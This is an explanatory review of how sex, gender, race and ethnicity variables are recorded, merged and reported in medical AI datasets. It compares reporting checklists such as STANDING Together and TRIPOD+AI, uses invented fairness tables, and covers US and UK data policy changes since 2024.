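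However, audits can reintroduce the American categories. When an article didn't specify whether a category was a race or an ethnicity, Rajeswaren and colleagues decided by the US federal standard. If they used the same standard to judge mislabelling, they would have counted an error in a British study that correctly listed "White" and "Black" under ethnicity. The two-step question also needs adapting, since the evidence for it comes mostly from English and Spanish speakers in the United States. A hospital in Seoul or São Paulo would have to test its own wording before relying on the answers.

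## STANDING Together, TRIPOD+AI and other standards for medical AI

SAGER and the JAMA guidance are rules for authors, who often can't find out how a hospital filled in a column. STANDING Together also covers the people who build the dataset, who are more likely to know. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out its 29 recommendations. Eighteen are for curators, who assemble and describe a dataset, and 11 are for users, who develop or test AI models on it.

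### How the panel reached agreement

Researchers in Birmingham, England, led the project. Its original funding was for work on racial and ethnic bias, but the team widened the scope because the characteristics that matter for health differ between countries and can interact. They drafted 30 items from a review of existing standards and a survey. They then used the Delphi method, in which a panel votes and comments on each item, then votes again after the organisers revise the wording.

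| Stage | Voters | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First online round, autumn 2022 | 194 | Drop an item if 75% vote to exclude it | None dropped |
| Second online round, late 2022 | 106 | Same | None dropped |
| Third online round, spring 2023 | 71 | Same, for one late item only | Item kept |
| Two-day meeting, June 2023 | 26 | Keep an item if 70% vote to include it | Three removed, one added |

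The online rounds removed no items, which isn't surprising because three quarters of voters had to favor removing an item. The 26 people at the meeting made all the cuts. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that tired survey respondents may accept most items without much thought. They report input from 58 countries, but this includes people who only looked at the drafts online, and the online voters came from 25 countries. The votes show that a fairly broad group found the items reasonable, but not that better descriptions of data lead to fairer models.

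### What curators and users should report

Six of the 18 items for curators bear directly on demographic columns. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Item | What curators should describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1e | How they grouped people when combining sources | Two hospitals' race lists, reduced to five shared groups |
| 1.1f | Changes over time in how staff collected the data | The year a gender identity question was added |
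| 1.2a | The groups in the data, why they chose those groups, and any known to be absent | No category for non-binary patients |
| 1.2b | How they obtained each person's characteristics, and any recoding | Clerks' entries, later merged into one race and ethnicity column |
| 1.3b | Changes to the original data, with the reasons | Both original columns published next to the merged one |
| 1.3c | How much is missing, why, and whether this differs between groups | Race blank for twice as many Asian as White patients |

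Item 1.2b is the most useful for preventing conflation. Curators should explain "whether attributes have been coded, condensed, derived, or modified", and give the proportions recorded as "unknown", "other" and "prefer not to say". Alderman and colleagues prefer patients' own answers. If a clerk or computer supplied the value instead, curators should say so and explain why.

Item 1.1f could have helped Walsh and colleagues with their suicide study. They could have seen from a note on when the medical centre began collecting gender identity that the older "gender" column recorded something else.

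Before testing a model, users of a dataset should name the groups at risk of worse performance (2.2a). They should report results for each of these groups with a measure of uncertainty (2.2d), then look for performance gaps in other groups (2.2e). They should also report whether they used a characteristic as an input, a stand-in for something else or the thing to predict (2.2c), and justify that use. Justifying the sex input in the Kaiser HIV model would probably have required mentioning that M was partly a stand-in for men who have sex with men.

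STANDING Together doesn't prescribe a list of variables or universal definitions of sex and gender. Alderman and colleagues chose this flexibility because caste or tribe, for example, can matter more than race in some countries. A hospital in Seoul can therefore follow the recommendations without adopting American categories. However, a curator can also describe a column headed "gender" in detail without noticing that it contains sex. A reader could spot that mistake if the description were accurate, but MIMIC's description, "genotypical sex", is almost certainly wrong.

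### The other standards compared

Three reporting checklists overlap with STANDING Together. *TRIPOD+AI statement*, by Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), covers studies that develop or test a prediction model, whether it is a simple formula or a neural network. It shares eight authors with STANDING Together. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, by Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), updates a checklist for AI that reads scans. STARD-AI, for studies of diagnostic accuracy, followed in September 2025 (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). The STARD-AI row below relies on a paraphrase of the checklist in *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that maps its own methods to the checklist's 40 items.

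| Standard | Patients' demographics | Definitions of those variables | Results by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| STANDING Together | Yes (1.2a, 1.2c) | Yes: origin, categories and recoding (1.2a, 1.2b) | Yes, with uncertainty (2.2d, 2.2e) |
| TRIPOD+AI | Yes (20b) | Only if the variable is a predictor (9b) | Yes, for key subgroups, with confidence intervals (23a) |
| CLAIM, 2024 update | Yes, for training and test data separately (36) | No specific item | Yes (37), including where the model worked best and worst (38) |
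| STARD-AI | Yes, for training, validation and test data (25) | No specific item | Indirectly, through an assessment of bias and fairness (23) |

All four standards cover demographics and fairness in some form, but only STANDING Together consistently covers how the demographic variables were obtained. TRIPOD+AI comes close with item 9b, "Clearly define all predictors, including how and when they were measured". Predictors are a model's inputs, so the item applies to the M or F in the kidney equation, but not to a race column that researchers use only to check an X-ray model afterwards.

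Under item 9c of TRIPOD+AI, when measuring a predictor takes subjective judgement, authors should describe the qualifications and demographics of the people who judged it. Read literally, if race is a predictor, this would include a registration clerk who guessed a patient's race from a surname. Few authors could supply that information, and Collins and colleagues were probably thinking of doctors who interpret scans or symptoms.

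The 2024 update made CLAIM slightly worse on this point by deleting an item on defining the data elements that go into and come out of a model. The loss is small, since that item wouldn't have covered a race column that was neither an input nor an output. CLAIM is stricter about diagnoses. Tejani and colleagues reject "white matter lesion burden" as too vague a description of a finding on a brain scan and want the location, size and number of lesions, but they have no comparable rule for "race".

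Collins and colleagues also merge sex with gender and race with ethnicity. Their glossary's definition of fairness gives "race/ethnicity, sex/gender" as examples, and their discussion recommends data on people of different "sexes/genders, and races/ethnicities". The slash may mean "whichever of the two you have", but an author could easily copy the merged terms as column headings.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the quality of prediction studies and their risk of bias, meaning flaws that could distort the results. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used the tool, describes 16 questions on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they evaluated it, grouped under four headings: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. A vague sex input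 would most naturally come up under predictors. A race column used only for subgroup results has no obvious place, so a reviewer who cares about it would do well to check it separately.

FUTURE-AI (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) is guidance on building and running AI tools, and 117 experts from 50 countries contributed to it. It organises 30 best practices around six principles, including fairness. A general commitment to fairness can prompt a developer to compare groups, but the developer still has to find out what "F" means in the hospital's data.

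Most of this work also predates the spread of large language models in medicine. Collins and colleagues wrote TRIPOD+AI, and Alderman and colleagues wrote STANDING Together, without these models in mind, though both teams expect their principles to carry over. Item 9b is harder to apply to a model that reads a doctor's whole note, because the note may mention "this 40-year-old Hispanic woman" in passing and has no sex or race field to define.

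### A study that passes with the wrong variables

A hypothetical paper describes a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, with the image as its only input. The paper lists patients by "gender (male, female)" and "race/ethnicity (White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, other)". It reports sensitivity with a confidence interval for every group, and no gap between groups exceeds four percentage points.

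| Item | What the authors can point to | What readers still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI 20b, patient characteristics | The table of gender and race/ethnicity | Who chose the M or F |
| TRIPOD+AI 23a, performance in subgroups | Sensitivity and intervals by group | Where Black Hispanic patients were counted |
| CLAIM 36, demographics of each dataset | The same table for training and test patients | Whether the two hospitals used the same categories |
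| STARD-AI 23, bias and fairness | A paragraph on the four-point gap | Whether "Asian" hides a larger one |
| STANDING Together 1.2b, origin and recoding | Nothing | All of the above |

The researchers could truthfully tick the first four items. They could also skip TRIPOD+AI's item 9b, because the model has no demographic inputs. If sex were an input, "sex: male or female, from the health record on the day of the X-ray" would probably satisfy the item without explaining where the record's entry came from.

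The checklists are still useful. Without items 20b and 23a, the authors might have published only a pooled sensitivity, leaving readers with no group results to question. TRIPOD+AI also has a sensible rule for old data: authors should state when they don't know something that an item covers. But authors can't admit that the origin of "gender" is unknown unless they recognise this themselves, and nothing in items 20b or 23a would prompt them to check.

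The TRIPOD+AI checklist for abstracts is weaker still, because none of its 13 items covers results by group. A doctor who reads only the abstract may therefore see only the pooled figure.

### Separate variables and detailed groups in radiology

Paul Yi and colleagues fill part of this gap in their May 2025 review of bias testing in radiology. They advise researchers not to combine sex with gender or race with ethnicity, and to prefer detailed groups to broad ones. The pneumonia paper does not meet any of these three recommendations.

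The advice is easiest to follow when a hospital asked separate questions. Researchers can then report Black Hispanic patients as a separate group, and report Korean and Indian patients separately. Many radiology teams have much less detailed data. The standard file format for medical images has a field called "Patient's Sex", with the options M, F and O for "other", and scanners usually copy the entry from the hospital's records. A team with only that field can't separate sex from gender, but it can call the field "recorded sex" instead of "sex/gender".

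The same goes for race and ethnicity. Researchers can't separate the two in MIMIC's single column, and a British dataset with one ethnicity question has no separate race variable. For teams using these datasets, Yi and colleagues' rule against combining variables becomes a rule about disclosure, much like item 1.2b.

Results from Movva and colleagues and from Bachina and colleagues support the preference for detailed groups. These groups are often small, so researchers should publish counts and intervals for each one.

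### A model fairness table

The two tables below apply these recommendations together to an invented model that flags emergency patients likely to develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, within 48 hours. In this example, a hospital tested the model on 24,000 patients, using the same threshold for everyone. The first table describes the variables.

| Variable | Source field | Definition | Categories | Missing |
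|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded sex | "Gender" on the registration screen | A clerk's entry, from an identity document or the patient's answer | F, M | None, because the field is compulsory |
| Gender identity compared with sex assigned at birth | Two questions on the intake form since March 2023 | The patient's own answers, which the researchers combined | Cisgender; transgender or a different term | 9,600 (40%): 7,900 came before the questions existed and 1,700 didn't answer |
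| Ethnicity | Registration question | Whether the patient, or a relative, answered yes to "Hispanic or Latino" | Hispanic, not Hispanic | 1,500 (6%) lack ethnicity, race or both |
| Race | Registration question with several boxes and a space for detail | The boxes that the patient or a relative ticked | White, Black, Asian (with detailed groups), remaining patients | See ethnicity |

The second table gives the results. "Cases" are patients who developed sepsis, and the interval is the 95% confidence interval for the false negative rate.

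| Group | Patients | Cases | Missed | False negative rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All patients** | 24,000 | 1,200 | 264 | 22% | 20–24% |
| Recorded F | 12,400 | 560 | 134 | 24% | 21–28% |
| Recorded M | 11,600 | 640 | 130 | 20% | 17–24% |
| Cisgender | 14,160 | 678 | 141 | 21% | 18–24% |
| Transgender or a different term | 240 | 12 | 5 | 42% | 19–68% |
| Gender identity missing | 9,600 | 510 | 118 | 23% | 20–27% |
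| White, not Hispanic | 12,580 | 640 | 128 | 20% | 17–23% |
| Black, not Hispanic | 4,100 | 220 | 53 | 24% | 19–30% |
| Black and Hispanic | 400 | 20 | 6 | 30% | 15–52% |
| Other Hispanic | 3,000 | 140 | 34 | 24% | 18–32% |
| Asian, not Hispanic | 1,920 | 100 | 24 | 24% | 17–33% |
| – Chinese | 800 | 44 | 7 | 16% | 8–29% |
| – Indian | 500 | 24 | 5 | 21% | 9–40% |
| – Korean | 300 | 16 | 8 | 50% | 28–72% |
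| – No detailed group | 320 | 16 | 4 | 25% | 10–49% |
| Remaining patients | 500 | 20 | 4 | 20% | 8–42% |
| Race or ethnicity missing | 1,500 | 60 | 15 | 25% | 16–37% |

A note under the table would list the remaining patients: 190 American Indian or Alaska Native, 60 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and 250 of more than one race. A full version would also include false positive rates and calibration.

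The intervals come from the Wilson formula, which Walston and colleagues include in their supplement. If *p* is the share of cases missed, *n* the number of cases and *z* = 1.96, the limits are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For Korean patients, *p* is 0.5 and *n* is 16, which gives 0.50 ± 0.22. With no misses in five cases, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 43%, while the simpler textbook formula gives 0% to 0%, which would imply that the model never fails.

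With the usual merged column, the same data would show false negative rates of 20% for White patients, 24% for Black and Asian patients, and 25% for Hispanic patients. The largest gap would be five percentage points, and the Korean result would not appear.

That result could still be due to chance. If the model missed 22% of cases in every group, it would miss eight or more of 16 about 1.3% of the time, but roughly one in seven tables with a dozen separate groups would contain a result that unlikely. The hospital has good reason to look at the eight missed patients' records and collect more cases, but it doesn't yet have good evidence that the model fails Korean patients in general.

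The figures for transgender patients are even less certain, and they cover only people who came after the form changed and answered both questions. The table can't show how the model performs for transgender patients among the other 9,600.

### Whether checklists change practice

There is little evidence so far that the newer checklists have changed what authors report. Walston and colleagues found no clear rise in the reporting of results by group, but they searched the literature in November 2024, a few months after TRIPOD+AI and the CLAIM update and before STANDING Together came out, so their review is better used as a baseline for later comparisons.

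A study can score well overall on a reporting checklist and still leave out demographic details. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* scored studies of models that detect disease around dental implants. On average, the studies met 73% of the CLAIM items, and the lowest-scoring study met 67.5%, but none reported patients' demographic and clinical characteristics separately for the training and test data. These results illustrate why CLAIM, as Tejani and colleagues point out, was never meant as a scoring system.

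Other evidence concerns the uptake of these standards. In February 2025 the European Association of Science Editors, which had commissioned SAGER, recommended STANDING Together to editors as a way to get authors to check what their datasets lack. In December 2025, *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* introduced a scoring system for comparing the completeness of model reporting across fields. Such comparisons should eventually show whether reporting improves, but they will reveal conflation only if raters also check how authors defined their variables.

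As with the JAMA guidance, the easiest improvements will probably be the ones editors can make themselves. An editor can require a "source field" column, but only someone at the hospital can fill it in correctly.

### Privacy, burden and small groups

Alderman and colleagues warn that rare characteristics can identify someone, especially if another dataset covers the same patients, and that a record of someone's sexual orientation could lead to prison or execution in some countries. Item 1.2c therefore allows curators to publish totals instead of individual entries when the entries could endanger patients.

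Totals don't remove the risk entirely. If the hospital deleted the Korean row from its table to protect those patients, anyone could subtract the other detailed groups from the Asian total and recover the 16 cases and eight misses. The hospital would have to hide at least one more row.

Publishing only totals also limits fairness testing. If a public database gives the number of transgender patients but doesn't mark their records, outside researchers can't test how well a model works for them. The hospital could run the model itself and publish the group's results, which protects the records better but requires staff time and the developer's cooperation. For a group at real risk of persecution, leaving the result out may be the right choice, as long as the authors explain the gap.

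Researchers can also reasonably complain about the burden. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* reviewed 16 publications with guidance for radiology alone. A team with a diagnostic X-ray model could fall within the scope of STANDING Together, TRIPOD+AI, CLAIM and STARD-AI, which have about 165 items and subitems between them, many of them overlapping. Alderman and colleagues accept that small teams may struggle and want funders to pay for the work. They also hope people will answer with short reflections rather than just yes or no, which would produce better answers but take longer.

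Most of the work of documenting demographic columns needs doing only once per database. STANDING Together lets users refer to a source dataset's existing documentation if it is still accurate for their version. If MIMIC's maintainers wrote five good sentences about the gender and race columns, thousands of later papers could cite them. A hospital that develops a model on its own records has no such documentation to cite, but its researchers can at least ask the registration staff how the data were recorded.

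The last objection is that results for small groups are too noisy to publish. Item 2.2d of STANDING Together lets authors omit results for a group they named in advance only if they have no data on it. This rule is defensible when the uncertainty interval appears next to the result, as it would for the 12 transgender sepsis cases.

CLAIM's item 38 is riskier because it has authors identify the groups in which the model worked best and worst, and small groups are the most likely to land at either extreme by luck. In the sepsis table, the worst result comes from 16 Korean cases and the best from 44 Chinese ones. Reporting only those two would highlight some of the least reliable numbers in the table. STANDING Together handles this better by separating groups that researchers name in advance from gaps they find by searching. The 50% would deserve more weight if the hospital had named Korean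 patients beforehand because of earlier findings than if someone had noticed it while scanning the rows.

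## Government definitions since 2024 of race, ethnicity and sex

Hospitals and researchers take many of their demographic categories from government forms, so a change to an official question eventually reaches the datasets that AI developers download. *A New Playbook*, a 2026 paper on state health data, explains that state health departments often calculate figures such as diabetes rates by race using definitions that match the Census Bureau's population estimates. Since 2024 the US government has merged its questions on race and ethnicity and then told agencies to stop asking about gender identity. A review for the British government recommended asking about both sex and gender identity, with sex as the default.

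### One question for race and ethnicity

The revised Directive 15 took effect on 28 March 2024. The White House budget office, OMB (2024), replaced the separate questions on Hispanic origin and race with one: "What is your race and/or ethnicity?" People can tick every box that applies. "Hispanic or Latino" is now a category alongside White, Black and Asian, and "Middle Eastern or North African" has its own box instead of counting as White. Agencies must also collect data on more detailed groups by default, unless OMB accepts that the burden or privacy risk outweighs the benefit.

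The main reason was that the old race question had no fitting category for many Hispanic people. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of Hispanic people either gave no race or were counted only under "Some Other Race". Most other federal forms can't offer that option, so these people must choose a race they don't identify with or skip the question.

OMB relied most on the Census Bureau's 2015 National Content Test, which tried different versions of the questions on a sample of 1.2 million homes. The combined race and ethnicity question reduced confusion and drastically cut the use of "Some Other Race" by Hispanic respondents. That drop alone wouldn't show that the new answers were better, since any form that lists Hispanic as an option will draw people away from "other". The Bureau therefore reinterviewed respondents in about 75,000 cases to learn how they understood the questions and preferred to identify.

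Critics feared that Black Hispanic people would tick only "Hispanic" and be left out of the data on Black Americans. OMB's evidence on this was mixed. In the 2015 test, the estimated number of Afro-Latinos did not differ significantly between the two formats, and was slightly higher with a combined question that had detailed boxes. But in later interviews, about half the Afro-Latino participants ticked only "Hispanic or Latino" on the combined question, although they had ticked both "Hispanic or Latino" and "Black" when they signed up.

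The large test is a better guide to national totals than the interviews, because the interviews started with people who had already ticked both boxes, so any inconsistency in their answers could only lower the count. The interviews show that the same person may report being Black and Hispanic on one form and only Hispanic on the next, which matters for anyone who links records over time. OMB adopted the combined question and made further research on Afro-Latino responses a priority.

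### Comparing old and new data

A researcher who combines records from before and after the change can match some groups much better than others.

| Group | 1997 questions | 2024 question | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic, any race | Yes to the Hispanic question | Ticked Hispanic, alone or with other boxes | Fairly well |
| White, not Hispanic | Includes Middle Eastern and North African people | Excludes those who tick only the new box | Fairly well, if the researcher adds them back |
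| Black and Hispanic | Yes to Hispanic, and Black as a race | Ticked both boxes | Uncertain |
| Race of Hispanic patients in general | Often blank or "other" | Often no second box ticked | Poorly |

The new Middle Eastern or North African category can change a model's published results even if the model stays the same. Suppose 1,000 patients with a disease count as White under the old definition, and 60 of them are Middle Eastern or North African. The model misses the disease in 27 of those 60 and in 188 of the other 940. Under the old definition, the false negative rate for White patients is 21.5%. Under the new one, it is 20% for White patients and 45% for Middle Eastern or North African patients. An auditor who compared only the two White figures would wrongly report that the model had improved.

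A new box also doesn't catch everyone whom an outsider might put in it. When the 2015 test offered a Middle Eastern or North African category, only some people from three groups that commenters wanted to include chose it:

| Respondents | Chose the new category | Main choice without it | Main choice with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armenian | 12.6% | White, 90.8% | White, 79.0% |
| Sudanese | 8.0% | Black, 98.4% | Black, 87.2% |
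| Somali | 0.0% | Black, 96.2% | Black, 94.2% |

A hospital that recoded its old records by country of birth would therefore assign many people to a category they wouldn't choose themselves.

### Whether race and ethnicity should always be separate

Paul Yi and colleagues advise radiology researchers not to combine race with ethnicity. Directive 15 now combines them, on better evidence than most researchers have for their own categories. Some commenters told OMB that a combined question conflates two concepts and implies that Hispanic is a race. OMB replied that people differ on whether Hispanic is a race or an ethnicity, so it requires agencies to treat all the categories equally and report them as "race and/or ethnicity". Like Pfohl and colleagues' merged column, the combined question is not conflation in the strict sense, because OMB discloses that it combines the two.

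A combined question doesn't have to lose information, as long as the database keeps every box a patient ticks, which MIMIC's race column can't do. Researchers can still lose information later, when they make tables. OMB's expert group recommended the label "Multiracial and/or Multiethnic" for people who tick several boxes, and a table that counts them only in that row would group a Black Cuban patient with someone who has a White and an Asian parent.

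The advice to always separate race and ethnicity is too strong for forms. When the census asked about them in two questions, it got no usable race for more than two in five Hispanic people. The advice works well for stored data, provided it means keeping every answer a patient gave. A team with the two older columns should keep both, and a team with the new combined question should keep every box a patient ticked and report the question's wording.

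### A standard in force but under review

The 2024 standard still applies, but federal agencies have used it less than OMB first planned. OMB (2025) confirmed in September 2025 that its provisions "continue to be in effect" but postponed two deadlines. Agencies now have until 28 September 2029, six months longer than before, to change their existing forms. Their action plans were first due in September 2025. OMB extended that deadline to March 2026, and OMB (2026) extended it again to 28 March 2027. An OMB official said the 2025 extensions would let agencies work on the changes "while we review" them, according to Michigan Public (2025).

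TPM's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Census Bureau went back to the 1997 standards for its 2027 American Community Survey, a large yearly sample of households. Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reports that in September the Bureau proposed dropping race and ethnicity from the 2030 census.

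Opponents object to classifying people by race, so a lower rate of blank answers would not change their minds. The Census Bureau's proposed rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), starts from the census's constitutional purpose of apportioning seats in Congress. On this view, the count should be "colorblind" and race is an immaterial personal characteristic. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB's current director, objects to the directive itself as a more elaborate apparatus for classifying citizens by race. Without the categories, though, nobody can check whether a medical model misses more disease in one group than in another.

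The proposal, which had not been adopted as of mid-November, would leave the American Community Survey's questions unchanged. But in Axios's *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026), a former congressional census official said that the census provides the benchmark for all other samples. Grossi (2026), in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*, reports the same worry about birth, death and disease rates, which are calculated using population counts. A hospital could still test a model on its own patients without census data, but would find it harder to tell whether those patients resemble the people who live nearby.

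For several years, then, American datasets will mix both formats. A paper that cites "the federal categories" without a year will be ambiguous.

### The 2025 order on sex and gender

President Trump signed Executive Order 14168, *Defending Women From Gender Ideology Extremism and Restoring Biological Truth* (2025), on 20 January 2025. The order defines sex as a person's "immutable biological classification as either male or female". It defines a female as a person who belongs, "at conception", to the sex that produces the large reproductive cell, and a male as one who belongs to the sex that produces the small one. Federal agencies must write "sex" instead of "gender", and their forms may offer only male or female as answers to a question about sex and may not ask for gender identity.

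The order argues that replacing sex with a subjective sense of self undermines legal protections for women, and that policy based on truth is critical to scientific inquiry. It also states that "sex" is not a synonym for gender identity, which, taken alone, fits Albert and Delano's warning against sex/gender slippage.

As a definition for a data column, however, it has much the same problem as MIMIC's "genotypical sex". Nobody observes at conception which reproductive cells a person is destined to produce. The M or F still comes from a newborn's appearance, an identity document or the patient's answer. For most people all of these agree. But a person with complete androgen insensitivity has XY chromosomes and internal testes, and usually an F on the birth certificate. The definition includes no method for finding that out, so a clerk will enter F. HHS's *Defining Sex* (2025), guidance from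 the US health department, extends the definitions to outside partners and the public. Some major medical associations objected within days, according to *Major medical groups push back against Trump administration's 'sex-based definitions'* (Vaez, 2025).

The ban on asking about gender identity has affected data more than the definition of sex has. The Williams Institute's *Hundreds of federal surveys remove questions about sexual orientation and gender identity* counts about 360 federal data collections that dropped at least one measure of sexual orientation or gender identity in the year after the order, including 338 that dropped gender identity. Without the gender identity question, researchers can't identify transgender people by comparing their answers about sex and gender identity. Research on sex also suffered for a time. Becker and Ahmed (2025), in *Sex differences research is important!*,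 report that the National Institutes of Health's pages on sex as a biological variable went offline when agencies removed material on "gender ideology".

### Datasets with a new heading

Agencies also changed data that they had already published. Janet Freilich, a law professor, and Aaron Kesselheim, a professor of medicine, compared the wording of 232 health datasets with archived copies in a study published in *The Lancet* in July 2025. The datasets came from the health department, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Veterans Affairs, and all had been modified between late January and late March. Galvin's *Trump officials ‘secretly’ changed US health data in ‘gender ideology’ crackdown* (2025) gives the main counts, and The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* (2025) adds detail.

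| Finding | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Compared with an archived copy | 232 |
| Substantially altered | About half |
| "Gender" changed to "sex" | 106 |
| Classification changed, for example in a column heading | 89 |
| Noted that anything had changed | 15 |

In one case, the Department of Veterans Affairs published figures on veterans' use of health care in 2022 and did not change them until March 2025, when it renamed a "gender" column "sex". Freilich and Kesselheim needed an archived copy of each dataset, so their sample may not represent all federal datasets. They also left out datasets that agencies update routinely. They compared only the wording, so their study can't show whether anyone altered the numbers.

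If the numbers stayed the same, the new heading is a claim about something that happened years earlier, when a person answered a question or a clerk filled in a screen. Changing the heading can't change that event. Whether the new word is an improvement depends on what the form recorded:

| What the form recorded | Under "gender" | Under "sex" |
|---|---|---|
| Sex assigned at birth | Wrong | Right |
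| The person's own statement of their gender | Right | Wrong |
| An entry copied from an identity document | Unclear | Unclear |

Some of the edits probably belong in the first row. In a quarter of the altered datasets, the same data had carried both labels, so the new word made the description more consistent. An editor with the original questionnaires could have sorted the rest into the right rows, as Deb and colleagues would want MDCalc to do with its calculators. Readers can't tell which labels a blanket replacement corrected and which it made wrong.

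The edit also removes a clue, because a researcher who found "gender" above an M/F column had a reason to ask what the column recorded. The column now looks like a reliable record of sex, and a developer could describe it that way in good faith. Freilich similarly says that people who rely on a column title will get a wrong answer if the data reflect something else. On a page about trials for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), the heading "Are PTSD clinical trials gender diverse?" became "Do PTSD clinical trials include men and women?", which is a different question, since the answer to the first could be no while the answer to the second is yes.

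Authors can protect their work with little effort by giving the date they downloaded a federal dataset, looking up an archived copy and quoting the question from the original survey.

### The Sullivan review's case for sex by default

The US order gives priority to sex and bars federal forms from asking about gender identity. The British government's *Review of data, statistics and research on sex and gender* (2025) also gives priority to sex, but recommends that public bodies collect data on both. Alice Sullivan, a sociologist at University College London, led the review, which the government published on 19 March 2025. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Widespread loss’ of sex data in gender question confusion* (2025), Sullivan recommends that the "default target" of any sex question be sex at birth, with male and female as the answers, and that a separate question cover gender identity.

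| | Default variable | Asks about gender identity | Can identify transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies panel, 2022 | Gender | Yes | Yes, where forms ask both questions |
| US order, 2025 | Sex | No | No |
| Sullivan review, 2025 | Sex | Yes, separately | Yes, where forms ask both questions |

Sullivan begins with the problem that published outputs, including accredited official statistics, rarely make clear how they define sex. The same problem is common in medical AI. "Gender" began to replace "sex" on forms in the 1990s, and bodies that wanted to be inclusive later let people answer a sex question by identity. Sullivan argues that this has caused a "widespread loss of data", because a column in which some people report their biological sex and others their gender identity measures neither.

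Even a few people whose gender identity differs from their sex at birth can greatly change the data for a rare category. Take an invented register of 1,000 breast cancers, 990 in people born female and 10 in people born male. If five of the 990 are transgender men recorded as M, the register shows 15 male cases. A third of the cases available to train a model for male breast cancer would then be in people born female. Recording sex at birth and gender identity in separate columns would let researchers study transgender men and people born male properly.

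The loss can also affect care directly. In England, the cervical screening programme doesn't automatically invite people registered as male, so a transgender man with a cervix has to arrange his own test. Sullivan warns of risks to individuals, especially minors. A fixed default would also help anyone who pools data, because an F would mean the same thing across years and places.

Some replies concern the review's origins. The Trans Safety Network (2025) points out that the minister who commissioned it presented it as a response to "the slow creep of wokeism" in science. Kevin Guyan, a researcher on gender data quoted in TransActual's *Statement on the Sullivan Review*, calls the review a hangover from the previous government and notes that Sullivan is a prominent "gender critical" academic. Readers may reasonably examine the evidence more closely because of these origins, but the origins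 don't settle whether an undefined sex column is a problem. Albert and Delano, who start from a very different position, also found that it is.

The privacy objection is stronger. According to TransActual, a trans rights organisation, the present government has said that similar policies would unjustifiably invade people's privacy and might be incompatible with human rights law. A receptionist who can see both answers can identify transgender people as easily as a researcher can. Hospitals can restrict who sees the fields, but a default covering every public body would include many that have no medical reason to know who is transgender.

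Researchers at the University of Glasgow argue that the Sullivan Review's recommendations could lower the quality of research and limit academic freedom, in what Times Higher Education's *Trans research ‘at risk’ if data collection guidance adopted* (2026) describes as the first peer-reviewed academic response. They object to using a single, binary model of sex for all data, according to the University of Glasgow's *UK research and trans inclusion threatened by Sullivan Review recommendations*. The kidney equation is a good medical example of the problem, because entering a transgender man's sex at birth would probably give too low an estimate of his kidney function after a year on testosterone.

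This last reply is correct, but it is a stronger argument against using sex at birth for every purpose than against recording it. The hypothetical kidney patient's record should include his sex at birth (female), his hormone treatment and his identity as a man. A hospital that records only his current gender, or only his sex at birth, lacks the other two facts. For medical AI, Sullivan's pair of questions is therefore close to what the National Academies panel proposed, and the choice of default matters mainly on forms with room for one question.

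Asking about gender identity separately can also produce unreliable figures. The 2021 census of England and Wales asked whether people's gender identity was the same as their sex registered at birth. Some people with limited English seem to have misunderstood the question, and such errors can easily distort the count of a group as small as trans people. In June 2025 Humpherson, the head of the UK's statistics regulator, noted in *OSR's review of gender identity estimates for England and Wales* that statisticians had issued extra guidance on using the figures and were gathering views for new standard questions. The government hasn't committed to Sullivan's version. In April 2025 it told Parliament only that it was "considering the findings", according to Parallel Parliament's *Data, Statistics and Research on Sex and Gender Independent Review* (2025).

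### US rules for health records and AI devices

American hospitals mostly buy record software that the federal health technology office, ONC, has certified, so ONC's requirements shape the fields that AI developers later use. ONC's list of basic data elements, the United States Core Data for Interoperability (USCDI), refers to the 1997 version of Directive 15 and keeps race and ethnicity separate, even though another part of the government has a standard that combines them. A hospital that adopts the combined question can still fill both fields if its software copies a Hispanic answer into the ethnicity field and all other answers into the race field.

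ONC's HTI-1 rule of January 2024 made version 3 of the United States Core Data for Interoperability (USCDI), which included gender identity and sexual orientation alongside sex, the baseline from January 2026. HTI-1 also added a field called "sex parameter for clinical use", which records whether staff or software should apply male or female settings for a particular purpose, based on evidence such as organs or hormone levels. This field is closer than any M/F column to the input required for a kidney equation, and it puts Richardson's idea of choosing a measure of sex for the question at hand into machine-readable form.

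The same rule also required developers, from the start of 2025, to let users see 31 "source attributes" for predictive models supplied with certified software. These include whether the model uses race, ethnicity, sex or gender identity as an input, how representative the training data were, and how the developer assessed fairness. Users of the Kaiser HIV model could have learned from such a list that sex was an input, but not where the M or F came from, because none of the attributes covers how staff collected the variable.

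After the executive order, ONC announced that it would not enforce the gender identity and sexual orientation requirements and issued version 3.1 of the list without those two elements. In December 2025 it proposed another rule, HTI-5, that would remove the source attributes as part of a wider cut in regulation. The argument for removal is that they require a lot of work from developers and few clinicians look at them. That may be true, but hospital staff who choose models would lose one of the few standard places to check for demographic inputs.

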